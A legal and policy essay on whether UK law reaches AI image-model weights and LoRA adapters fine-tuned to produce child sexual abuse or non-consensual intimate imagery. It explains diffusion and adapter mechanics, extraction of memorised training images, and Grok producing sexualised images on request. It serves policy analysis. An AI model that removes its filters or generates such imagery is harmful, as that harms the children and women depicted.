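# Criminalising the possession and distribution of AI model weights fine-tuned for sexual abuse imagery

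## How image models are adapted for abuse and shared

An image-generation model produces a picture from a written description or alters an existing picture. Most people use these models through commercial apps, but several companies also publish theirs as files that anyone can download, run on a home computer and change. Artists and advertisers change them for ordinary work. Other people change them to produce sexual images of children or nude images of real women, then share the changed files. In recent years, lawmakers in several countries have started to consider whether the criminal law should cover such files separately from any images they produce.

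Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of anyone under eighteen. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, use NCII only for imagery of adults, since imagery of a child is never consensual. They add that NCII must depict a real, identifiable person, while some definitions of CSAM include imagery of children who do not exist. Both terms have largely replaced phrases containing the word "pornography", which, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, falsely implies consent.

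This abuse predates current image models. In December 2017, Reddit users were putting the faces of female celebrities into nude photographs with a face-swap model. The early tools took some skill and gave uneven results; one undressing program from 2019 failed on pictures of men because its developers had trained it only on women. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 as a free download, was a far stronger image model, and video models followed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, counted 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026).

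### How noise becomes a picture

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights. The surrounding code is short and mostly public, so anyone who has the weights file can run the model. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, has 2.6 billion weights in its main network (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). At two bytes per weight, they take up about 5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film. A base model is a general model like SDXL as its developer released it, before anyone else adapts it.

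Most current image models work by diffusion, in the form that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts from real pictures and spoils them. The computer takes a picture and mixes in random static:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls over 1,000 steps from almost 1, where the picture is nearly intact, to almost 0, where only static remains. In each round of training, the computer picks a step at random and adds the corresponding noise to a picture. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to another picture.

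To generate an image, the computer works in the other direction, starting with a frame of pure static. It uses the network to predict the noise in the frame, subtracts a portion of that noise, adds a little fresh static (except at the last step), and repeats. The network predicts the noise as though there were a picture under the static, even though there never was one, and the frame gradually comes to resemble the kind of picture the network was trained on.

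Ho and colleagues' model took no instructions. Text-to-image models add a second network that turns the user's words, the prompt, into numbers that steer the prediction at every step. Newer models are also much more efficient because they remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*).

This procedure is the same whatever the pictures show. Because the network learns visual concepts separately, a prompt can combine two that never appeared together in training. A base model can therefore draw an astronaut riding a pig. The Internet Watch Foundation explains that, in the same way, a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them unless a safeguard prevents it.

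### Fine-tunes and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants better pictures of livestock and continues the training on photographs of cows. The model keeps its general ability, but its output shifts towards the new material. Training that changes every weight needs expensive hardware and produces a second file as large as the original.

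Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round this. They were working at Microsoft on language models, but the method carries over to images. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Take one layer of the network and write its weights as a grid of numbers, W. Instead of changing W, the method freezes it and trains a correction to be added on top, so that the new layer is

W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the user picks it. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of exactly the same shape as W, so the two add up cell by cell. B starts out as all zeros, which means that an untrained adapter changes nothing.

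The saving comes from B and A being thin matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W independently, while BA can change every entry only in r coordinated patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that a narrow task needs few such patterns, and their experiments on language models supported this.

In Stable Diffusion 2, for example, the network starts with 320 channels, according to *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Podell and colleagues list a multiplier of 4 for its deeper levels, which makes those levels 1,280 channels wide. A square layer of that width has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 numbers. With rank 16, A and B each have 1,280 × 16 = 20,480 numbers, so together they have 40,960, or 2.5% as many as the layer.

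Rank 16 is also the usual choice. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image adapters of every kind from a large hosting site and could read the rank of most of them. The table shows their figures alongside the calculations for the 1,280-wide layer.

| Rank | Numbers in the adapter for one layer | Share of the full layer | Share of adapters surveyed by Africa and colleagues |
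|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,240 | 0.6% | 17.5% |
| 16 | 40,960 | 2.5% | 47.4% |
| 32 | 81,920 | 5% | 14.8% |
| 128 | 327,680 | 20% | 1.7% |

Because adapters are thin, they are easier to train, store and share than full models. Training adjusts far fewer numbers, so it can run on consumer hardware. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that 20 to 30 existing pictures and as little as 15 minutes can be enough to capture one child's likeness. In the largest language model that Hu and colleagues tried, a full copy took 350 gigabytes and an adapter 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions needed about 354 gigabytes instead of 35,000. Adapters for image models often take up a few megabytes, about as much as a phone photograph. People can send files that small through any messaging service, and nobody can count the copies once a file has left a public site.

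An adapter is a set of corrections to a particular base model, and it works only with that model or a close relative. More than two thirds of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues fit one family of base models, Flux. A person who holds an abusive adapter therefore usually also needs a base model to generate images, and millions of other people hold that same model for innocent reasons.

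### Five kinds of file

People exchange adapted models in forums, in private channels and on model hubs, which are websites where users upload, find and download models. Hugging Face and Civitai are two of the largest hubs. The files differ in ways that are important when defining them in legislation.

The most common worry about imagery of adults is the adapter that reproduces one person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found tens of thousands of these on public hubs, and 96% of the roughly 2,000 they labelled by hand depicted women. Such an adapter may have been trained only on clothed photographs, and an actor might commission one of herself. The prompt and the other files the user loads with it determine whether it produces a portrait or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders leave a sexual purpose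 off the label to stay within the hubs' rules.

An adapter for sexual content teaches the base model a type of body or act rather than a particular person's likeness. Versions that depict invented adults are lawful in many places, but there is no innocent equivalent for versions that depict children, which circulate alongside likeness adapters. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models on one dark web forum, some of which reproduced identified children while others supplied sexual acts or anatomy. Users can load several adapters at once, and their corrections to the base model add together. Mai and colleagues see this as a difficulty for offences that assume a single file holds the whole capability. In their example, neither a general editing model nor an adapter for one individual is a generator of abuse imagery, but the two together are.

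An image editor tuned to undress people needs only one photograph of the target, not a separate adapter for each victim. It uses inpainting, in which the user marks part of a picture and the model fills it with something that suits the surroundings. Photographers use the same technique to remove objects such as lamp posts. A nudification tool applies it to clothing, and its maker has trained or configured it to put a naked body there. The maker never learns who the victims are, unlike the maker of a likeness adapter, who has a particular person in mind.

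Users also make merges, which combine the weights of two or more models or adapters. Hu and colleagues note that because an adapter's update, BA, has the same shape as the original weight matrix, W, a user can add the two once and save the result as a new W. People do this with several adapters, or take a weighted average of whole models. The result looks like any other full-size weights file. Someone with the original base model can subtract it to see the total change, but it is much harder to determine how much each source contributed. Mai and colleagues describe the methods for linking a derivative to its parent as nascent. A person may therefore have a merge without knowing that it was made partly from an abusive model or adapter.

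The last category is uncensored models, which their makers have trained or altered so that they no longer refuse or filter certain content. Users want these general models for adult art or violent fiction, and sometimes because a filter kept blocking harmless requests. Uncensored models can often produce abuse imagery too, but so can some unaltered base models, and this ability alone is weak evidence of why a person has the file. In a Savanta poll reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. That result concerns developers' responsibilities and doesn't show how those adults would want someone who merely downloads such a model to be treated.

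### Running a file at home and using an app

A user can access any of these abilities either by downloading the weights and running them on a private computer, or by sending a picture or prompt to a website or app whose operator keeps the weights on its own machines and sends back the result.

People who use a hosted nudification website don't have to run a model themselves. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 such websites in 2024 and recorded what each one advertised, without uploading anyone's photograph. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Half said they expected users to have the pictured person's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm it. Half offered to depict the person in a sexual act. Five sold their highest-paying customers access to a programming interface, which lets another site or program send pictures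 to the tool automatically.

The important legal difference between hosted apps and downloaded weights is who holds the weights. The customer of a hosted app never has them, so an offence of possessing the weights cannot apply to the customer, though it might apply to the operator. The operator can see every request, can filter or log them, and depends on other businesses for hosting and payment. A user who downloads the weights has the file and can run it without anyone else seeing. A developer may ask for contact details and agreement to a usage policy before letting someone download the weights, but as Mai and colleagues observe, this records who obtained the model and cannot constrain what they do with it. The user can also run a local copy without the developer's filters.

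Not all of this abuse requires specialised files. In December 2025 users of the social network X got Grok, its built-in chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures of women and girls from ordinary photographs. Ding and colleagues cite an independent count of about 6,700 images an hour over one day. Grok is a general commercial product whose weights stay on the company's servers. Its users possessed no abusive model, so a ban on possessing one would not have affected them.

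### Who is harmed, and by which act

An abusive model harms two groups of people. The first is the people its output depicts, such as a classmate in a fake nude or a child actor whose likeness someone has put into an adapter. The second is the children whose abuse images were used to train it. These children may never be recognisable in the model's output, but someone has used the record of their abuse to make more abuse imagery.

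The Internet Watch Foundation has found adapters trained on images of known victims. Anyone who keeps such a file can go on generating images of the same child in new scenes of abuse. The foundation's analysts say they can often tell some pictures are synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the event never took place.

Researchers have found known CSAM in LAION-5B, a very large public collection used to train general image models, so harm through training is not limited to models built for abuse. A person could also, in principle, adapt a model for abuse without using any abuse images and have it draw only children who do not exist. There would then be no children in either group, at least so far. Those who would still punish the maker have to argue on other grounds, such as how others will use the file, or the charity's view that this imagery normalises sexual violence and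 raises the risk of offending against real children.

A law could criminalise making such a file, sharing it or possessing it. Making it is the act closest to the abusive purpose, since the maker chooses the training images. Sharing it makes it impossible to recall. Possessing it is the furthest from any finished image, and a ban on possession would cover the widest set of people: collectors who intend to use the model, but also hub moderators, researchers, and owners of merged models who never learned what went into them. The Internet Watch Foundation, in *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, wants the European Union to ban all three acts for models fine-tuned to generate child sexual abuse imagery. It is much less clear whether the same bans should apply to models that reproduce an adult's likeness, editing models that undress people, or general models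 that have only lost their filters.

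## Whether model weights are already covered by laws on illegal images

In Britain it is already a crime to make, share or possess an indecent photograph of a child, and the same applies to realistic AI-generated pictures. If the weights of an abusive model counted as such a picture, prosecutors could charge anyone who possesses them without a new offence. The argument that they do count relies on wording from the 1990s, when people had begun to keep photographs as computer files.

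### The Protection of Children Act and stored data

Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to take or make an indecent photograph of a child. In 1978, the offence covered photographs on film and paper. *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos* of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 extended it to computer data and a new category, the pseudo-photograph.

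Section 7 of the 1978 Act defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, however made, that "appears to be a photograph". The law treats it as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. The word "photograph" covers negatives as well as prints, and data "stored on a computer disc or by other electronic means" that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". A parallel provision covers data that can be converted into an indecent pseudo-photograph.

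Courts have readily applied the Act to ordinary image files. Goldberg (1996), in *Data stored in computer are "photographs"*, reports the case of a computer specialist at the University of Birmingham who stored data on his employer's computer that he could display and print as indecent pictures of children. The judges held that the data were photographs, although Parliament could not have foreseen the technique in 1978. The Court of Appeal later ruled that downloading or printing such data can count as "making" an indecent photograph, according to a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, *R v Jonathan Bowden* (1999).

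The courts have been stricter about what counts as a pseudo-photograph. The law firm Swan Turton, in *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo photograph*, describes a man who had taped part of a photograph of a naked body onto a photograph of a girl of about ten. Magistrates in Bristol convicted him, but on appeal the judges held that two pieces of paper visibly taped together do not appear to be a photograph. They accepted that a photocopy of the item might have appeared to be one. Holding paper material that could easily be turned into a pseudo-photograph is therefore not enough for an offence, although holding electronic data that could be turned into one can be. The dispute over model weights is about how far the rule for electronic data extends.

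### Whether weights can be "converted" into a picture

The literal argument is that section 7 covers model weights because they are data stored on a disk, and a person with ordinary software can produce an indecent pseudo-photograph from them. Section 7 does not require the conversion to be quick or simple. An encrypted image file also needs a program and a password before anyone can see the picture.

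It is hard to say which pictures the owner of a model's weights already possesses, because the weights alone do not determine a picture. A compressed file such as a JPEG describes one picture. The decoding program is the same for every file, adds nothing about the subject and gives the same result each time. A password unlocks an encrypted picture without changing it. With a model, the prompt determines the subject and random static determines much of the composition, so changing either one changes the picture. Programs usually produce the static from a number called a seed, and with a 32-bit seed a single prompt can give about 4.3 billion pictures.

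In one situation, a model works much like a compressed file. The same weights, prompt, seed and settings, run on the same software, will normally produce the same picture, so someone who deletes an abusive picture but keeps all of these can get it back. A prosecutor could reasonably call this combination stored data, but would have to find the prompt and the seed, and the charge would concern that one picture rather than the model.

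The rest of section 7 also fits single pictures better than model weights. It lists stored data alongside the negative, which holds one photograph. Whether a pseudo-photograph shows a child depends on the impression it gives, and a jury cannot get an impression from looking at a weights file. The police would first have to generate an image using prompts of their own choosing, and a different prompt might have produced an unrelated image, such as a landscape.

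The most serious objection to the literal reading is that it covers far too much. If the ability to produce abuse imagery were enough, some unaltered base models would be indecent pseudo-photographs, and on the reasoning in Bowden everyone who downloaded them would be guilty of "making" one. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright case against the company behind Stable Diffusion, the High Court found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded later versions of the model many times, perhaps millions. A prosecutor might answer that only models specialised for abuse should count, but the word "capable" does not distinguish them from base models. The word also fits adapters badly, since they produce nothing on their own.

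The High Court said in the Getty case that a statute is "always speaking", so courts normally read it in the light of later inventions, including ones that nobody foresaw. The court also quoted limits that Lord Wilberforce set on this principle in 1981. Courts should be much less willing to extend a statute to something "different in kind or dimension" from its original subject, and they may not fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done. The files in the Birmingham case were a new way of storing photographs, but a generator is not really a way of storing them, except to the extent that it has memorised some.

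### Memorised pictures

A model has memorised a training picture if someone can get a near copy of it back out. The best-known demonstration is from early 2023, when Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion, then a model of 890 million weights trained on 160 million pictures. They counted a picture as extracted only if the copy was almost identical, which they measured by the average difference between the two:

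distance = √(sum of squared differences ÷ number of values compared)

Each value is the brightness of one colour at one point, on a scale from 0 to 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the main threshold for a successful extraction was 0.15. One extracted portrait, of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, came within 0.031 of the original. A generated picture of Barack Obama was easy to recognise but more than 0.3 away from every training picture, so the researchers did not count it.

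Models are far more likely to reproduce pictures that appear many times in their training data, so the researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated ones and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in all, starting from different static each time. The results normally vary, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly the same, the researchers took this as a sign that the model was reproducing something it had memorised, and compared the result with the training data.

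*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that this extracted 94 pictures under the strict threshold and 109 when people checked by eye. That is roughly one extraction for every 3,200 captions, among the pictures most likely to be extracted. The paper's headline figure of over a thousand comes mostly from much smaller models the team trained for the purpose.

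Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched the earlier attack with several orders of magnitude less computation and recovered training pictures from other systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some came from systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Webster also described "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training picture and varies only part of it.

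Image models memorising their training pictures is still a problem. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) lists defences that work during the original training, defences that retrain the finished model to forget certain pictures, and defences that steer the model away from a memorised picture as it generates. The paper's new method is of the last kind. This matters for a possession offence because steering doesn't change the weights. The file still holds whatever it held before, and someone running a private copy can leave the steering out.

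These results concern large base models. Adapters can have far more space per training picture. The main file for early versions of Stable Diffusion is 3.44 gigabytes, or about 21 bytes for each of its 160 million training pictures. One uncompressed picture at the size the model used takes nearly 800,000 bytes, so the file is too small to hold them all, though it could easily hold a few hundred. A 4-megabyte adapter trained on 20 pictures has 200,000 bytes per picture, which is enough for a good JPEG of each.

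An adapter may have room to store a picture without having stored it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for recovering training pictures from small fine-tunes and adapters. Its tests included models that hobbyists had trained on as few as five pictures and then published. The researchers trained their own adapters at rank 64, four times the usual rank, to capture fine detail, so a typical adapter may keep less.

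If an adapter trained on real abuse images reproduces one of them nearly intact, the stored-data argument becomes much stronger, because the file lets its holder see a particular illegal photograph again. The prosecution would still have to extract the picture and match it to a known original. It also could not use this argument against someone holding a model that had learned from abuse images without memorising any.

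### Two copyright rulings on what weights contain

No reported criminal case has settled whether model weights contain images, but two courts considered a similar question in copyright disputes in November 2025.

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London for training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped most of its claims because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs. The remaining claim was that Stability had imported and distributed an "article" that was an "infringing copy". Getty accepted that the weights held no copies of its photographs, but argued that they were still an infringing copy because making them had involved copying the photographs, which would have been an infringement if done in the United Kingdom.

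Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can be one. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, even if only for a moment, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Experts on both sides accepted that the model can produce memorised pictures, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's.

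GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that its chatbot could recite. According to the accounting firm PwC's *LG München*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be chance. It held that the model's weights contained the lyrics, and that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court applied that exception only to preparing the training data, not to what the model kept afterwards, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction of song lyrics*.

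The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest. In London nobody claimed that the model's weights held a particular photograph, while in Munich GEMA showed that another model's weights held particular lyrics. A court could accept both rulings by treating weights as a copy of a work only when someone can extract that work from them. German scholars disagree about whether weights are a copy even then. A lecture by Förster (2026) cites one who finds the Munich reasoning convincing at its core and another who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work.

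Both rulings have been appealed. In December 2025 the judge in the London case gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point novel and one on which reasonable lawyers may differ (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno. The music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that this judgment was not yet final and that OpenAI's appeal against the earlier Munich ruling was still pending.

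Only part of this reasoning carries over to the 1978 Act. A copyright claim requires a court to find a copy of an existing work, whereas a pseudo-photograph need not be a copy of anything, and stored data need only be capable of conversion into one. Getty's loss on "infringing copy" therefore does not rule out the argument that model weights are such data. The Munich ruling does not bind English judges, but its reasoning would help a prosecutor with evidence that a model had memorised an abuse image, because reproducing lyrics from a model's parameters is similar to converting stored data into a photograph.

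The penalties also differ, since a company that loses a copyright case faces an injunction and damages, while a defendant under the 1978 Act faces prison. A copyright claimant need only show that its version of the facts is more likely than not, but the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and English courts are reluctant to resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute against the accused. Even the finding that a file can be an "article" is narrow, because the judge tied her reading of "possession" to the copyright statute.

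### Abuse images in a public training set

A general model could also be legally suspect if its training data included abuse images, because it may have memorised some of them. Stability AI drew training data from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion captioned links to pictures on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items of CSAM in it, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the linked pictures probably possessed illegal images. He was also concerned that repeated copies of the same picture could reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

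LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it almost at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations including the Internet Watch Foundation. The clean-up did not change models already trained on the old list.

None of this shows that Stable Diffusion contains an abuse image. Suspected items made up about one in 1.8 million entries, and the extraction rate was tiny even among heavily duplicated pictures. Still, an image that circulates for years may appear many times in a web collection, and such repetition is what leads models to memorise images. Researchers cannot easily check for this, because a successful extraction would produce an illegal image.

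### Why ministers concluded there was a gap

Campaigners had been telling the government that existing law did not cover these models. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment in 2024 to cover them, but the government at the time did not adopt it. That December she described the models as "specific, specialist and currently beyond the reach of the police", according to PoliticsHome's *Crime And Policing Bill Expected To Criminalise AI Models*.

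Ministers came to agree, and the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that AI-generated CSAM was already illegal to make, possess and distribute, but that fine-tuned models were "not currently illegal". The factsheet does not discuss the stored-data wording, but its conclusion is sound because the argument that this wording covers model weights is weak for most models. A prosecutor who relied on that argument might lose and set a precedent that protected other offenders, or might win and leave everyone with a capable base model open to the same charge.

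The old law still covered many of the people involved. Someone who trains an adapter on abuse images and keeps them is guilty of possessing the images, and someone who uses the adapter to generate more is guilty of making them. It was much harder to charge a person found with only the adapter, such as a buyer who had not yet used it or a seller who had deleted the training pictures. The factsheet describes offenders selling such models for significant profits, and a web page with links to models of 128 named victims of abuse. The new offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSA image-generator, the statutory term for such a model, does not require proof that the file contains a picture.

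## Why the law punishes possession of images, manuals and tools

Weights that contain no picture are more like instructions or equipment than a photograph, and the law already has offences of possessing certain instructions and equipment. A possession offence punishes a person for having a thing, whether or not they use it. Some of these offences require the prosecution to prove that the holder meant to commit a crime with the thing, while others require only possession and leave the holder to explain why they have it. Which approach should apply to an abusive model depends on the reasons behind the older offences.

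### Images

When Britain banned taking and distributing indecent photographs of children in 1978, keeping them remained legal. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 made possession an offence, and the maximum sentence is now five years. The prosecution must prove that the defendant had the photograph in their custody or control. In R v Porter (2006), the Court of Appeal held that people no longer possess pictures they have deleted and cannot recover.

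A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they had a legitimate reason for having the photograph, that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect it was indecent, or that they were sent it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Lawyers call this a reverse burden because the defendant has to prove the defence, instead of the prosecution having to disprove it.

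The usual justification for punishing possession of child abuse photographs has two parts, both of which the US Supreme Court accepted in Osborne v Ohio (1990). Each photograph is a lasting record of a child's abuse, so each new viewer adds to the harm. Demand for photographs also gives abusers a reason to make more, and punishing buyers and collectors should shrink the market.

The market argument is weaker for someone who downloads one free copy of an old picture, because that person pays nobody and the abuse would have happened anyway. *Child Pornography and Proportionality* (2022) answers this with a theory of "aggregate harm" offences, under which an act with little effect of its own can still be seriously wrong if it breaks a rule that benefits society when people follow it. Millions of downloads together sustain a trade, even though each one changes almost nothing.

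Neither part of the justification fully covers a synthetic picture of a child who does not exist. Parliament has nevertheless banned possession of realistic computer-made pictures and, since the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, of some drawings. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children, and that its growing volume could make real victims harder to identify.

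Police also value the offence because it is easy to detect. The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of known files, and officers can check a device against it in about 15 seconds. The factsheet describes border trials in which travellers agreed to have 44 devices examined. Of these, 70% produced useful intelligence, about a third of it relevant to child protection. The sample is small, but it shows how a search for files can lead police to children at risk.

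### Manuals and terrorist documents

Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 extended the ban from pictures to words, making it an offence to possess any item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". According to a government *Fact sheet*, the National Crime Agency had highlighted documents with detailed advice on how to groom a child and escape capture, and ministers believed there might be a gap in the law on possessing them.

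The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder planned to follow the advice. The defences are almost the same as for photographs, and the defendant again has to prove them. The maximum sentence is three years. Every prosecution in England and Wales needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS).

There have been few prosecutions for possessing a paedophile manual. The CPS's *Prosecutions for possession of a paedophile manual* lists the number of charges that reached a first hearing each year from 2016 to 2021: 10, 15, 30, 19, 13 and 16, or 103 in total. The figures do not include verdicts. The numbers are probably low partly because people who own such manuals often also have illegal pictures, which carry a longer maximum sentence.

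The original section 69 did not cover advice on making pseudo-photographs, so it left out most guides to generating abuse imagery with AI. According to the factsheet on the 2026 Act, the Internet Watch Foundation found one such guide in March 2023 and learned of another in May, on building models from existing abuse images. Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore extends the offence to advice about "creating CSA images", and section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland. Neither section was in force when the Act received royal assent.

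Even the wider offence probably does not cover model weights. A weights file is an "item" under the 2015 Act, which defines the term as anything in which someone has recorded information. But the item must also contain advice, and an adapter changes what a program produces without giving the user instructions. A text file of suggested prompts supplied with the adapter would be much easier to bring within the offence.

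Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 has a similar structure and a maximum sentence of fifteen years. It covers collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant sympathised with terrorists. In R v G (2009), the defendant said he had collected the material to annoy prison officers, and the House of Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse.

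The judges in that case narrowed the offence to information that calls for an explanation, so an ordinary train timetable falls outside it even though a terrorist could use one. The burden on the defendant is also lighter than for manuals about child abuse. Once a defendant produces some evidence of a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Lawyers call attempts and conspiracies "inchoate" offences because they are steps towards a crime that may never happen. Lee's *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences* describes a more problematic group of British terrorism offences that impose liability even before preparation. At that stage, a person who has read a manual may not have decided to do anything.

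Curiosity can sometimes be a defence even to possessing dangerous objects. Chez Copeland faced six section 58 charges and two of making or possessing an explosive in suspicious circumstances. The explosives offence does not apply to someone with a "lawful object", and in 2020 a majority of the Supreme Court held that private experimentation could be one (judgment on BAILII).

### Tools

Many tools have both lawful and unlawful uses. The law on offensive weapons deals with this by separating two kinds of object. As the CPS summarises it, a person commits an offence by carrying in public an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury", or any other article that they intend to use that way. A knuckleduster is the first kind, so the prosecution does not have to prove what its owner meant to do with it. A hammer counts as an offensive weapon only if the carrier intends to hurt someone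 with it. The new British offence on CSA image-generators also uses the words "made or adapted for use", but it does not cover other tools on the basis of what a person intends to do with them.

The Fraud Act 2006 relies much more on intention. Section 6 bans possessing an article, including a computer program or data, for use in fraud. The prosecution must show that the defendant intended someone to use the article in a fraud, though it need not identify which fraud. Section 7 bans making or supplying such articles and carries a maximum sentence of ten years, compared with five under section 6.

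The CPS's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance gives the example of Charles Brown, whose computer held stolen bank and card details. A court convicted him under section 6 and of hacking into accounts, and the Court of Appeal reduced his total sentence from three years to two. The possession charge accompanied proof of what he had done with the details.

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* bans making, adapting or supplying a tool intending that someone use it for a hacking offence. It also bans supplying a tool believing that someone is likely to use it that way, and obtaining one for such a purpose. According to CPS guidance, "possession alone is not an offence".

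Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, asks countries to ban making and distributing tools designed mainly for hacking. It covers possession only if the holder intends to commit an offence with the tool, and it excludes authorised security testing. Section 1201 of US copyright law bans trafficking in devices for breaking copy protection, but not owning them. Trafficking is a crime only if the defendant acts wilfully and for financial gain. In the first criminal trial under that law, in 2002, a jury acquitted the Russian software company ElcomSoft after hearing that it had not meant to break the law.

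| Offence | Thing | What the prosecution must prove about the holder's or supplier's purpose | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | Indecent photograph of a child | Nothing | 5 years |
| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Advice on abusing children | Nothing | 3 years |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Information useful to terrorists | Nothing | 15 years |
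| Fraud Act 2006, section 6 | Article for use in fraud | Intention that someone use it for fraud | 5 years |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Hacking tool | Intention or, for supply, belief that criminal use is likely | 2 years |
| US copyright law, section 1201 | Device for breaking copy protection | Wilful trafficking for gain | 5 years for a first offence |

Possessing an illegal image or text is usually enough for a conviction, but for tools the prosecution usually also has to prove a criminal purpose. An abusive model works like a tool but produces illegal images, so lawmakers could reasonably follow either approach.

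### The dispute over hacking tools

Security researchers objected most to the part of section 3A on supplying a tool that the supplier believes is "likely" to help someone commit a crime. They test computer systems with the same programs that criminals use to break into them, and they often publish those programs for free. In *Business as usual*, Stuttard (2008), the maker of the website security testing program Burp, wrote that people had downloaded it 10,483 times in the previous month and that he was certain some of them used it unlawfully. He compared himself to a knife manufacturer, who also knows that some customers will misuse the product.

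Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in ITPro's *CMA amendments have "chilling effect" on security research* that the changes to the Computer Misuse Act could drive researchers out of the country. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that the government published guidance for prosecutors after industry lobbying.

The guidance asks prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool solely to commit hacking offences, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether it is widely used for lawful purposes and whether it has many users. They should also compare the offender's use of the tool with its original purpose. The current version adds that a supplier must believe, not merely suspect, that criminal use is likely. Whether the supplier gave the tool to a vetted group of professionals or posted it openly also matters.

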